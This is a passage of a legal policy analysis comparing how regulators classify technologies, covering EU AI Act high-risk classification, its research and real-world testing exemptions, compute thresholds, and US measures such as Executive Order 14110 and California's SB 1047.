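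The last row is awkward because the two companies did much the same thing but the Court weighed it differently. European Law Blog's *A regulatory conundrum in the platform economy, case C-390/18 Airbnb Ireland* (2020) agrees that Airbnb offered an information society service but finds much of the reasoning unconvincing. Passengers could also travel without Uber. Airbnb's rating system could lead to a host losing access to the platform, which resembles the power over drivers that counted against Uber. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had proposed treating control as the decisive factor and the creation of a new market as only a sign of control, but the judges did not rank the two.

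The blog's more important objection is that a test relying heavily on price control may distinguish between industries more than between degrees of responsibility. A home's value depends on its location, size, layout and much else, so a platform would find it hard to set rents and has little reason to try. A city car journey is far simpler to price. Such a test also encourages platforms to distance themselves from the services they profit from.

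Control is still a better test than resemblance in one respect, because a company can check its conduct against each item on the Court's list before launching a service. Under the *Aereo* approach, a court would ask what the service looks like to customers. Uber would probably still count as a taxi company, but Airbnb might well look like a letting agency.

### The dispute over broadband

American communications law explicitly classifies services by function, but this test has not produced a lasting answer. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service, such as telephone calling, lets members of the public send information of their choosing "without change in the form or content of the information". An information service offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information, among other things.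 The classification matters because telecommunications providers are common carriers, which must serve customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later relied on this status for net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites.

Home broadband does both. It carries data from place to place, and providers also run a system that translates a website's name into a numerical address. Many store copies of popular pages closer to their customers, and in the early years most also supplied an email account. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband combined all this into a single information service.

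The Supreme Court upheld that decision, again by six votes to three, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Justice Thomas wrote that the case depended on whether the parts were integrated, like an engine in a car, or separate, like a puppy and its leash. He reasoned that nobody would say a car dealer offers engines as well as cars. Justice Scalia, who dissented here and later in *Aereo*, answered that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to the door cannot deny that it offers delivery.

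Thomas did not claim to have found the best reading of the Act. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a Supreme Court case of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law that it administered. He thought the answer depended on how internet technology works, which was for the FCC to judge first. Since the FCC needed only a reasonable interpretation, it could later adopt another one, and it did so repeatedly:

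| Year | Decision | Classification of broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC, for cable broadband | Information service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court, *Brand X* | Accepted the FCC's choice |
| 2015 | FCC | Telecommunications service |
| 2018 | FCC | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC | Telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit | Information service |

In 2015 the FCC reasoned that customers now bought a connection to reach other companies' websites and videos, and cared little about their provider's email. It classed the address system and stored copies as tools for running the network. Its 2018 order, adopted in December 2017, again treated those features as part of what the customer buys. The 2024 order returned to the 2015 view. Each vote was three to two along party lines. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 classification in 2016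 and the 2018 one in 2019.

Broadband had changed between 2002 and 2015, so the first reversal had some technical basis. The later reversals are much harder to explain that way, because in both 2018 and 2024 ordinary customers used broadband to watch films, read the news and send messages. The commissioners disagreed about whether the provider was offering the means of getting information or only the line that carried it.

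In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The Sixth Circuit therefore owed the FCC no deference when it heard a challenge to the agency's 2024 order. On 2 January 2025 it set the order aside, holding that broadband providers offer an information service because they give users at least the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. The ruling ended the cycle for now, but mainly by moving the decision from commissioners to judges. It did not weaken the argument that providers mostly carry other people's data.

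*Aereo* was easier because nobody disputed that the company let its customers watch television. The argument was about whether the hidden machinery mattered. With broadband, everybody could see how the technology worked, but they disagreed about which part of it was the service. Classification by function is therefore a good defence against evasive design when people agree on the function, but it works poorly when a technology performs several functions at once, as modern AI models usually do.

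### AI systems with no single purpose

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Providers of high-risk systems must meet detailed requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, which in EU product law means the use the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Software sold to rank job applicants was high-risk, but a program that used the same techniques to rank holiday photographs was not.

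Classifying a technology by what it does makes sense for a product built for a specific task. The provider knows what the product is for, can test it on that task, and can be held to its own description of the product. This approach also leaves techniques themselves unregulated, so an inventor does not need permission to develop a better method of sorting.

A large language model is hard to classify under this scheme because its provider may have no particular task in mind. A single model can summarise a novel, rank job applicants and draft an answer to an asylum claim. If the law counted only the uses the provider had specifically planned, the model might fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, but if it counted everything the model could do, a company would have to satisfy the rules for recruitment, policing and border control before releasing a writing assistant. Leaving the duties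 to whoever later gives the model a specific purpose does not solve the problem either, because a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model.

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Under a compromise text it proposed that month, releasing a general-purpose system would not by itself make the system subject to the AI Act. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 instead extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk tasks. A provider could avoid these requirements by expressly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

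In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These duties would apply regardless of how customers used the models. The final compromise still regulated the model itself but called such models "general-purpose AI models". It added a second level of duties for the most capable ones, using training computation as a quick way to identify them. European Parliament Research summarises the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

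Intended purpose still matters alongside the new category. A language model now comes under the rules for general-purpose models, and a recruitment service built on it can also be a high-risk system. The lack of a commercial purpose no longer settles the classification of a model that its developer describes as experimental, because a model can be general-purpose without having any purpose. The developer may still avoid duties on other grounds, such as never releasing the model.

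### Disclaimers and linked agents in the 2026 draft

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that a senior official said it needed more time to provide legal certainty. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after legislators had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys from 2 August 2028.

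The draft calls intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls within the list of sensitive uses. A company cannot take its recruitment software off the list by having a manager approve every decision, because this does not change what the software is for. It also does not matter whether anyone has started using the system, since the provider must assess it before placing it on the market or putting it into service.

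A rule based on the provider's own description gives providers a reason to word their descriptions carefully, and the draft addresses this. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant as suitable for any office task. If its marketing, contracts and technical documents do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's other materials contradict it. For example, the company could not rely on a contract that forbids use in recruitment while advertising the time the assistant saves when shortlisting candidates.

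This is stricter than the Council's 2022 text, which focused on the provider's instructions, and it closely resembles the American approach to test kits sold for research only. By the same logic, a "for research purposes only" notice would count for little on a product whose sales pages are addressed to personnel departments. The draft also shares the American approach's weakness, because a provider that describes its system's limits clearly and consistently in every document can still sell a system capable of high-risk work. A customer who then gives the system a high-risk purpose may become legally responsible as a provider, but authorities would have to find that customer to enforce this.

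The European Commission takes a similar approach to systems made of several parts. A recruitment company might use one AI agent to extract facts from applications, another to score them and a third to draft rejections, and argue that each performs a minor task. Under the draft, the Commission would classify the whole arrangement as one system if the agents' joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This rule expressly covers AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Separable parts that do not contribute to that purpose stay outside the high-risk category.

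Horion, a lawyer whom Pinsent Masons quoted on the draft, thought that the draft would stop companies from escaping the rules by artificially splitting a system into parts. The reasoning is close to Breyer's in *Aereo*, because it doesn't matter to a job applicant whether one program or three produced the rejection. But the Commission had an advantage over Breyer because it could state its principle before anybody had built a business on the opposite assumption.

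Some small tasks are exempt even within the listed uses. For example, a program that sorts school applications by year of entry is exempt if it does not evaluate the applicants. It loses the exemption if it labels material as more or less useful to the person deciding, or if it profiles people. Providers decide whether their systems qualify, but they must record their reasons and register the systems. An authority can penalize a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

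For regulated products, a manufacturer's description of purpose offers even less protection from high-risk classification, because the Commission looks at what happens when the system fails. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* discusses software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Even if the manufacturer describes its purpose as saving energy, the software is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. If the product also needs an outside safety assessment, the software is high-risk.

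All this is provisional. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission was expected to adopt a final version after reviewing the responses. It appears not to have done so by early October 2026. Like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, the final version will not be binding.

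### The case for a number

A numerical threshold may appeal to anyone who has followed the broadband dispute. Broadband changed category when the FCC's majority changed, but a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold whichever party is in power. Aereo's investors also had to wait for the Supreme Court to learn whether their business was lawful. With a compute threshold, as with the one-tonne limit for chemicals, a developer can calculate the figure in advance and a regulator can check it without deciding what a product essentially is.

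The usual reply is that numerical thresholds become outdated. A rule about small antennas written in 1976 would have been wrong by 2014, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation. Language about purpose or function lasts longer because it does not name a quantity. The word "perform" covered a service that nobody in Congress could have described in 1976, although it took a divided court to establish that.

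Companies can also design around numerical thresholds. Aereo designed its service to exploit what looked like a precise rule, under which a transmission that only one person could receive was private. A developer facing a computation threshold has a similar incentive to divide one large training run into several smaller ones and report each separately. To prevent this, a legislator must specify which runs belong together, and this again requires a judgement about function, much like the Commission's treatment of linked agents.

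The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can change the figure or designate models below it. Developers have less certainty than they would under a fixed threshold, but an outdated figure does less harm because a capable model below it can still face the heavier duties. This depends on the Commission noticing the model, which is easier after release than during private training.

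## The EU AI Act's exclusions for research and testing before release

The AI Act keeps research outside its rules through three provisions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that developers make and use solely for science. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, whatever the motive. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. None was in the original proposal, and the three overlap awkwardly, mainly because different institutions wrote them at different times.

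### How the exclusions entered the Act

Article 2 of the European Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, excluded military systems and some international police cooperation, but not research. A recital on manipulative AI said that the ban should not stifle legitimate research that followed recognised ethical standards and did not expose people to harm. Most duties began when a provider placed a system on the market or put it into service, so a system that never left the laboratory was arguably outside them. But a research group that used its own high-risk system day to day could be putting it into service, and the proposal did not exempt such use.

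*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) reports that nobody reviewed the Act's impact on academic research during drafting. It lists several groups of scholars who criticised the early drafts for having no research exemption, including Smuha and colleagues (2021) and Bogucki and colleagues (2022).

The Council of the EU was the first to address the gap. Slovenia's compromise text of November 2021 excluded AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 kept this exclusion and added a broader one for any research and development activity regarding AI systems. Read literally, the broader exclusion set no point at which it stopped applying, and would have covered experiments on the public as well as those in a laboratory. The Council is very unlikely to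 have intended this, because the same text contained new articles on real-world testing and on the consent of the people involved.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act excluded research, testing and development only until release. The work had to respect fundamental rights and EU law, and the exclusion expressly did not cover real-world testing. Parliament also wanted the Commission to be able to adopt further rules to prevent abuse of the exclusion.

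In the final Act of June 2024, the Council's exclusion for science became Article 2(6) and Parliament's exclusion for early work became Article 2(8). The negotiators extended both exclusions to cover models as well as systems. They dropped the Commission's power to write rules against abuse, so an authority that suspects abuse can rely only on the wording of the exclusions. The carve-out in Article 3(63) was added late, along with the category of general-purpose models.

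### Colonna's warning about arbitrage

Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, warned during the negotiations that the exemption could become a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage, in her chapter *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023). Drawing on the chapter, Wernick and Meding argue that modern research involves many partners, often including private companies, and that in such partnerships it is hard to foresee when scientific research turns into product development. They conclude that any relief for academics should not let commercial developers avoid a provider's duties.

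Recital 25 of the final text, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, states that a system released as a result of research must comply with the Act. Suppose a company pays a university to develop software that infers emotions from faces. The university trains the system, uses it for two years as a scientific instrument, and publishes its findings. If the company then builds a product on the results, that product needs the same documentation and risk management as one the company developed itself.

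The exemption still covers the two years of work at the university. This matters little if the danger lies in the finished product's effect on customers. Colonna's warning is therefore strongest for systems that could do harm during development, for example because they are unusually capable or the experiments involve real people.

Other critics think the exemptions protect too little. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, argue that unclear boundaries could push research out of the EU, and that the Act relies on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research. Their complaint about clarity is fair, but the one about commerce is weaker, since Article 2(8) protects a company preparing a product just as well as a university. Commercial activity matters mainly because the definition of placing on the market requires it.

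### Article 2(6): systems built for science

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model from the Act only if it was both built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose". If a laboratory buys recruitment software to study its errors, the software does not qualify, because the vendor did not develop it for science. A system that a laboratory built for science also loses the exclusion if the university later uses it to select students.

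The exclusion also covers the system's output. This helps cross-border work because the Act can apply to developers outside the EU if people use their system's output within the EU. A Canadian laboratory could run a research-only system in Montreal and send the predictions to colleagues in Lyon without bringing the system under the Act.

The exclusion covers putting a system into service, so it continues without a time limit after the system enters regular use. An astronomy group could use its own classifier every night for ten years and still be exempt. A change of purpose ends the exclusion. There is no agreement on which work counts as "scientific", especially in company laboratories.

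Wernick and Meding consider the exclusion very narrow. On their reading, it covers in-house research and direct use by a research partner, but not placing on the market. They also take Recital 25 to mean that a system fails the "sole purpose" test if anyone may use it for product-oriented research. That goes slightly beyond the recital's text, which keeps "any other AI system" used in research under the Act, meaning systems that were not developed and put into service solely for science. A purely scientific system would not necessarily lose its status because a product team might find a use for it, although letting the team use it might put that status at risk.

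As worded, Article 2(6) excludes qualifying systems from the whole Act, including its bans on systems such as certain tools for emotion recognition or social scoring. But Wernick and Meding argue for a narrow reading, because the legislators put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when they drew up the list of bans. They add that researchers who run somebody else's banned system in-house could be liable as deployers. Fines for breaking the bans go up to €35 million. An academic who wants to show how badly such a product works may therefore face more legal risk than one who builds a similar system from scratch.

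The newest bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. For child sexual abuse material, the recitals also recognise legitimate red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, where national law provides a defence. Neither point is a general research exemption, but both are clearer than anything the Act offers people who study emotion recognition.

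### Article 2(8): everything before release

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model until somebody places it on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act as it stood at the end of July 2026, has the same wording.

The exclusion covers an activity, whereas Article 2(6) covers a system. The activity does not have to be scientific, and it does not matter who carries it out or why. Other EU law still applies, so a games company that trains a system on its customers' messages must comply with data protection law from the start.

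The exclusion ends when a product is released, and later research does not restore it. A company that keeps experimenting with a product it already sells must still keep that product compliant.

Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether anyone must then check a trained model for compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. The Act does not make the earlier work unlawful in retrospect, but for high-risk systems it requires information at release that can only come from that work. Providers must document their design choices and show how they governed their training data and dealt with bias. A start-up that kept no record of where its training data came from did not breach the Act at the time, but it may be unable to sell the resulting system. Wernick and Meding, again citing Colonna, note that providers therefore have to plan for compliance during research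 and development, even though the exclusion lasts until release.

### General-purpose models

Unlike the other two provisions, which are exemptions from the Act, Article 3(63) excludes unreleased research models from the definition of a general-purpose model, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to them.

Recital 97 repeats the exclusion in Article 3(63) but limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The word "sole" does not appear in the article. The difference would matter to a company that experiments with an unreleased model and also lets its staff use it for ordinary work. The company could argue that it is still using the model for research under the article's wording, but not under the recital's. How far the Act applies to such internal use is disputed in any case.

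Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which seems to leave no room for an exemption. Wernick and Meding think that research on these models has a separate exemption, which is not binding because it appears only in the recitals. On another reading, the binding carve-out in Article 3(63) would already apply to these models until release, because the recital describes what "the definition" should not cover and systemic-risk models are a class of general-purpose models. No court has chosen between the two readings.

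Recital 109, the provision most favourable to scientists, would exempt people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties of general-purpose model providers, and only encourages them to comply voluntarily. Unlike the exclusion in Article 3(63), this exemption would still apply after a model is released. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and no article contains an equivalent exemption for scientists who release a general-purpose model, so a university that relied on Recital 109 alone would be taking a considerable risk.

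There is also some doubt about whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply to general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding think the rest of the Act points to separate exceptions for these models, but the two articles refer to "AI models" without qualification, and the ordinary meaning of that term seems to include them. The question makes little difference before release, because the result is the same either way.

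### Tests outside the laboratory

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 3(57), such testing is meant to gather reliable data on a system in its intended use and check whether it meets the Act's requirements. Bizzaro and Napolitano write that a system loses the research privilege once someone uses it in a real environment with real data. The definition depends on the environment, so running software on 50,000 old medical records in a locked office is still laboratory testing, even though the data is real.

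Under the definition, a real-world test does not count as placing on the market or putting into service if the developer meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Otherwise, the developer loses that protection, and an authority could treat the test as the system's first use. The developer would then owe the full set of duties for an unfinished product.

The exception has little effect on systems outside the high-risk category. A company testing a music recommender on real listeners is not exempt from the Act, but the Act imposes almost no requirements on such a system. The detailed testing rules concern high-risk systems.

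Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer works under a plan agreed with an authority. Participants remain liable for damage they cause to others, but the authorities may not fine them for breaches of the AI Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the Commission. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes to develop certain systems in the public interest, such as disease detection, subject to strict safeguards.

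Article 60 allows tests outside a sandbox. The developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has to approve both the plan and the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This protects small companies from indefinite delays, but a test on the public can begin even if no official has read the plan.

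The developer must also register the test in an EU database under a unique identification number, with special arrangements for sensitive areas such as policing and border control. A test may last only as long as its objectives require and no more than six months, though the developer can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

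Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before they take part. The developer must tell them about the test's aims, expected length and any inconvenience, and how to have the system's decisions about them reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement tests that would be impossible if consent were sought. These tests must not harm the people concerned, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

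### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but not Articles 2(6), 2(8) or 3(63). It made more substantial changes to the rules on testing.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that Article 60 had covered only systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, credit scoring or policing, and not AI in regulated products. The Omnibus extended Article 60 to products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which include toys and medical devices. It created a new Article 60a for products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

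| Route | Systems it covers | Who agrees to the test |
|---|---|---|
| National sandbox | Innovative systems under national supervision | The national authority, through a sandbox plan |
| AI Office sandbox, if the office sets one up | Mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and very large platforms and search engines | The Commission's AI Office |
| Article 60 | The Act's listed sensitive uses and Section A products | The market surveillance authority, with silence for 30 days normally counting as approval |
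| Article 60a | Section B products, in countries that choose to allow tests | The authority named in the national framework |

In January 2026, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) described Article 60a as a scheme of voluntary agreements between the Commission and member states, each with its own arrangements for supervision. The adopted version instead lets member states write national frameworks, and they must notify the Commission before using them. A framework must require an agreed testing plan and apply most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent and the six-month limit. It does not have to include the requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, probably because some actions, such as a car braking, cannot be undone.

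Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to get at least one sandbox running, a year longer than before. A project that includes real-world testing in a sandbox needs only one combined plan. A Council of the EU document on the proposal gave 2028 as the expected start for an EU-level sandbox, but the adopted article only permits the AI Office to establish one. According to the Commission's presentation, a national sandbox can be used to examine how a general-purpose model behaves as part of a system. It cannot be used to judge whether the model complies with the rules for general-purpose models, because only the AI Office supervises those.

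Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the extended testing provisions apply. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements and the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how strictly an authority could enforce Article 60 against a test held before these take effect. A careful developer would follow Article 60 anyway, since the test is supposed to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements.

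The Omnibus did not resolve the uncertainty about research. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission statement, reports that stakeholders asked how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply in practice, especially to pre-clinical research and product development. Wernick and Meding note that when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in late 2025, it recognised the need for guidelines on this question, mainly with medical AI in mind.

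### Applying the exclusions to a project

Wernick and Meding drew a flowchart to help researchers work through these rules. The steps below cover much of the same material and add the new testing routes.

1. Establish whether the project involves a system or a model that the Act regulates, such as a banned practice, a high-risk use or a general-purpose model. If it does not, the research exclusions are unnecessary.
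2. Check whether anyone has placed it on the EU market. If so, Article 2(8) no longer applies and, on Wernick and Meding's reading, Article 2(6) does not help either.
3. If nobody has, check whether anyone has put it into service, including the developer for its own use. If so, only Article 2(6) can exclude it, and science must have been the sole purpose of both its development and its use.
4. If it is neither on the market nor in service, check whether the developer is testing a high-risk system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Such a test needs a sandbox, Article 60 or Article 60a. Other work at this stage falls under Article 2(8).
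5. Go through the steps again whenever the user, the purpose or the setting changes.

A group of university sociologists might train a classifier on 12,000 old job applications and compare its rankings with the employers' choices, to study how past decisions bias automated hiring. No hiring decision depends on the results. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but the classifier may not be high-risk, because its intended purpose is to study bias rather than to hire anyone. Even if it is, Article 2(8) excludes the sociologists' work from the Act while they build and test the classifier. Once they begin using it for the study itself, they have arguably put it into service for their own use, and the exclusion in Article 2(6) applies instead.

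They could also give it directly to a partner university for the same study. Whether they could put the code online is a separate and contested question. They would most clearly lose the exclusion by lending the classifier to the university's personnel department for one round of appointments. Scientific research would no longer be its only purpose, and the university could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Asking the department to treat the results as experimental would not change that.

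Article 2(6) does not apply to a start-up developing software to mark school exams, because the start-up intends to sell it. Article 2(8) does apply while its engineers train the software and test it on 5,000 old exam papers. If a school then tries the software on 200 pupils for one term, the start-up is testing a high-risk system for its intended purpose in a real school, even if it charges nothing and calls the arrangement a research collaboration. It needs an approved plan, a registration and the pupils' informed consent, with appropriate protection for participants who are vulnerable because of their age.

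If the start-up skips these steps, it cannot rely on the rule that a real-world test does not count as putting a system into service. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority could demand the risk management, documentation and human oversight expected of a finished product. If the start-up follows the steps, it can resume laboratory work after the test under Article 2(8) until it begins selling the software.

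The hospital case is the most difficult. A company has developed software that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital wants to try it on 300 emergency patients over four months, with doctors seeing the warnings. Medical devices belong to Section A of Annex I (Mondaq, 2026), and software like this is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. The company can now use Article 60, which it could not do before the Omnibus, but the rules on clinical studies of medical devices and any ethical review required by national law also apply.

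Article 61 requires consent before participation, but a patient with suspected sepsis may be too confused to give it, or unconscious. EU medical device law allows investigators, under strict conditions, to enrol emergency patients first and seek consent later. The AI Act has no equivalent outside law enforcement. Unless authorities can interpret the two laws together, the hospital may have to leave out some of the patients for whom the warnings matter most.

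Hospitals often begin testing software that warns doctors with a silent trial. The software runs on live patient data, but doctors don't see its warnings, and researchers later compare the warnings with what happened. It is unclear whether this counts as real-world testing under the Act. The software is working outside a simulated environment, and the Act's definition does not require any effect on patients. But the software's intended purpose is to warn doctors, and a trial that hides the warnings arguably doesn't yet test it for that purpose. Official guidance on this point would be useful to many hospitals.

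The answer could change again if academics built the software only to study how doctors react to automated warnings, and planned to delete it afterwards. Recital 25 preserves the real-world testing rules when it describes product-oriented research, and the exclusion in Article 2(6) contains no exception for such tests. On the wording, a purely scientific trial could therefore fall outside Article 60 even though it involves patients. The academics would still have to show that science was the software's sole purpose while doctors were using it to decide whom to treat. That would be hard to show, and would become harder as more patients' treatment depended on the warnings.

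The Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B. If legislators agree and leave the testing rules as they are, hospital trials of this kind would fall under Article 60a instead of Article 60, and would depend on whether each member state has adopted a framework.

### Two other ways to draw the line

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, regulate services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations, including companies, universities and research institutes, that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. This exclusion is broader than Article 2(8) because it covers use as well as development. A Chinese bank could use a language model internally for as long as it liked without being covered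 by the measures, whereas the EU rules may treat a system's first use inside a company as putting it into service.

The Chinese test is also easier to apply, since it is usually clear whether the public can use a service. It has no special rule for experiments on people. If the sepsis software used generative AI but only hospital staff could use it, the measures would probably not apply to the trial, however serious the consequences for patients. Other Chinese laws, including those on medical devices and personal information, would have to cover the risk.

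The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took almost the opposite approach in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024. The convention excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception depends on that potential, not on where the test takes place or whether the product is finished. A laboratory experiment that secretly analysed thousands of people's private messages could therefore come under the convention, while a harmless test in a public square might stay outside it.

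This fits the purpose of a human rights treaty better than a rule about laboratories would, and it covers harm that Article 2(8) leaves to other EU laws. It is also much less precise. The convention binds states rather than developers, and it sets no 30-day deadline, registration number or maximum length for a test. Each state that joins has to decide in its own law who assesses the potential for interference and when, so two states could reasonably disagree about the hospital's silent trial.

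## Training thresholds outside the EU, and whether research escapes them

American lawmakers wrote thresholds that apply to the training run itself, so their measures cover much work that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts. How much research escapes these thresholds depends on whether a law's duties begin before release, whether the purpose of the work matters, and whom the law exempts. Among the American measures, only New York's RAISE Act exempts anyone for doing research.

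### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are broadly capable models that could threaten security, for example by helping someone make a weapon. A company had to report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" such a model, describe how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and hand over the results of certain safety tests (Federal Register, 2023).

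The reporting duty began before training started. It did not depend on release or profit, so a company could not avoid it by calling a training run an experiment.

Until the Commerce Department set its own figures, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This was the only American threshold that an ordinary university laboratory could easily reach. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^23 FLOP cost only about $70,000. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released a genome model called Evo 2. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the order's biological threshold.

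The order used the word "companies", which left it unclear whether universities were covered. A proposed rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, published in the Federal Register (2024), defined companies to include more than commercial organisations, so the term could cover academic institutions and research centres. The trigger was equally broad, covering "conducting any AI model training run using more than" 10^26 operations, or planning to do so within six months. The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning.

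A university planning such a run for August would have had to notify the Bureau by 15 April, because the April notice covered everything planned up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent questions about security, test results and ownership of the weights, and the university would have had 30 days to answer. Even if it never trained another large model, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

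The Bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that compliance would require about 5,000 hours of work a year from all new respondents combined. It left biological models to a separate survey, so the proposal did not specify what the laboratories most likely to cross the lower threshold would have to report.

The rule covered research because the government wanted to know who could build these models and how securely they kept them, and a private experiment can reveal as much about that as a product can. The government based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President gather information about industry's ability to support national defence. The duty was also fairly light, because researchers had to report a run but did not need permission for it.

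President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised the rule. In June 2026 he issued Executive Order 14409, which, as published in the Federal Register, calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a classified benchmarking process determines this from the model's cyber capabilities. Developers can therefore ask about a research model before release, but the framework does not require them to.

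### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, which did not become law, would have required much more than a report. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered versions of those models that another developer had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

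The cost test excluded some runs that were above the computation threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the test would have excluded larger and larger runs, whatever their purpose.

The main duties applied "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. By then, the developer needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. More duties applied before the developer made the model available to others or used it for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model.

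Purpose played a small role in this second stage. Engineers could measure their model's errors without triggering the further duties, but the duties would apply if chemists in the same organization used the model to search for new catalysts, even though that is research. The bill had no general exemption for research and none for universities.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would damage academic work. Academics depend heavily on models that companies release openly, and Li thought companies would stop releasing them if they were held responsible for what others did with modified copies. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded.

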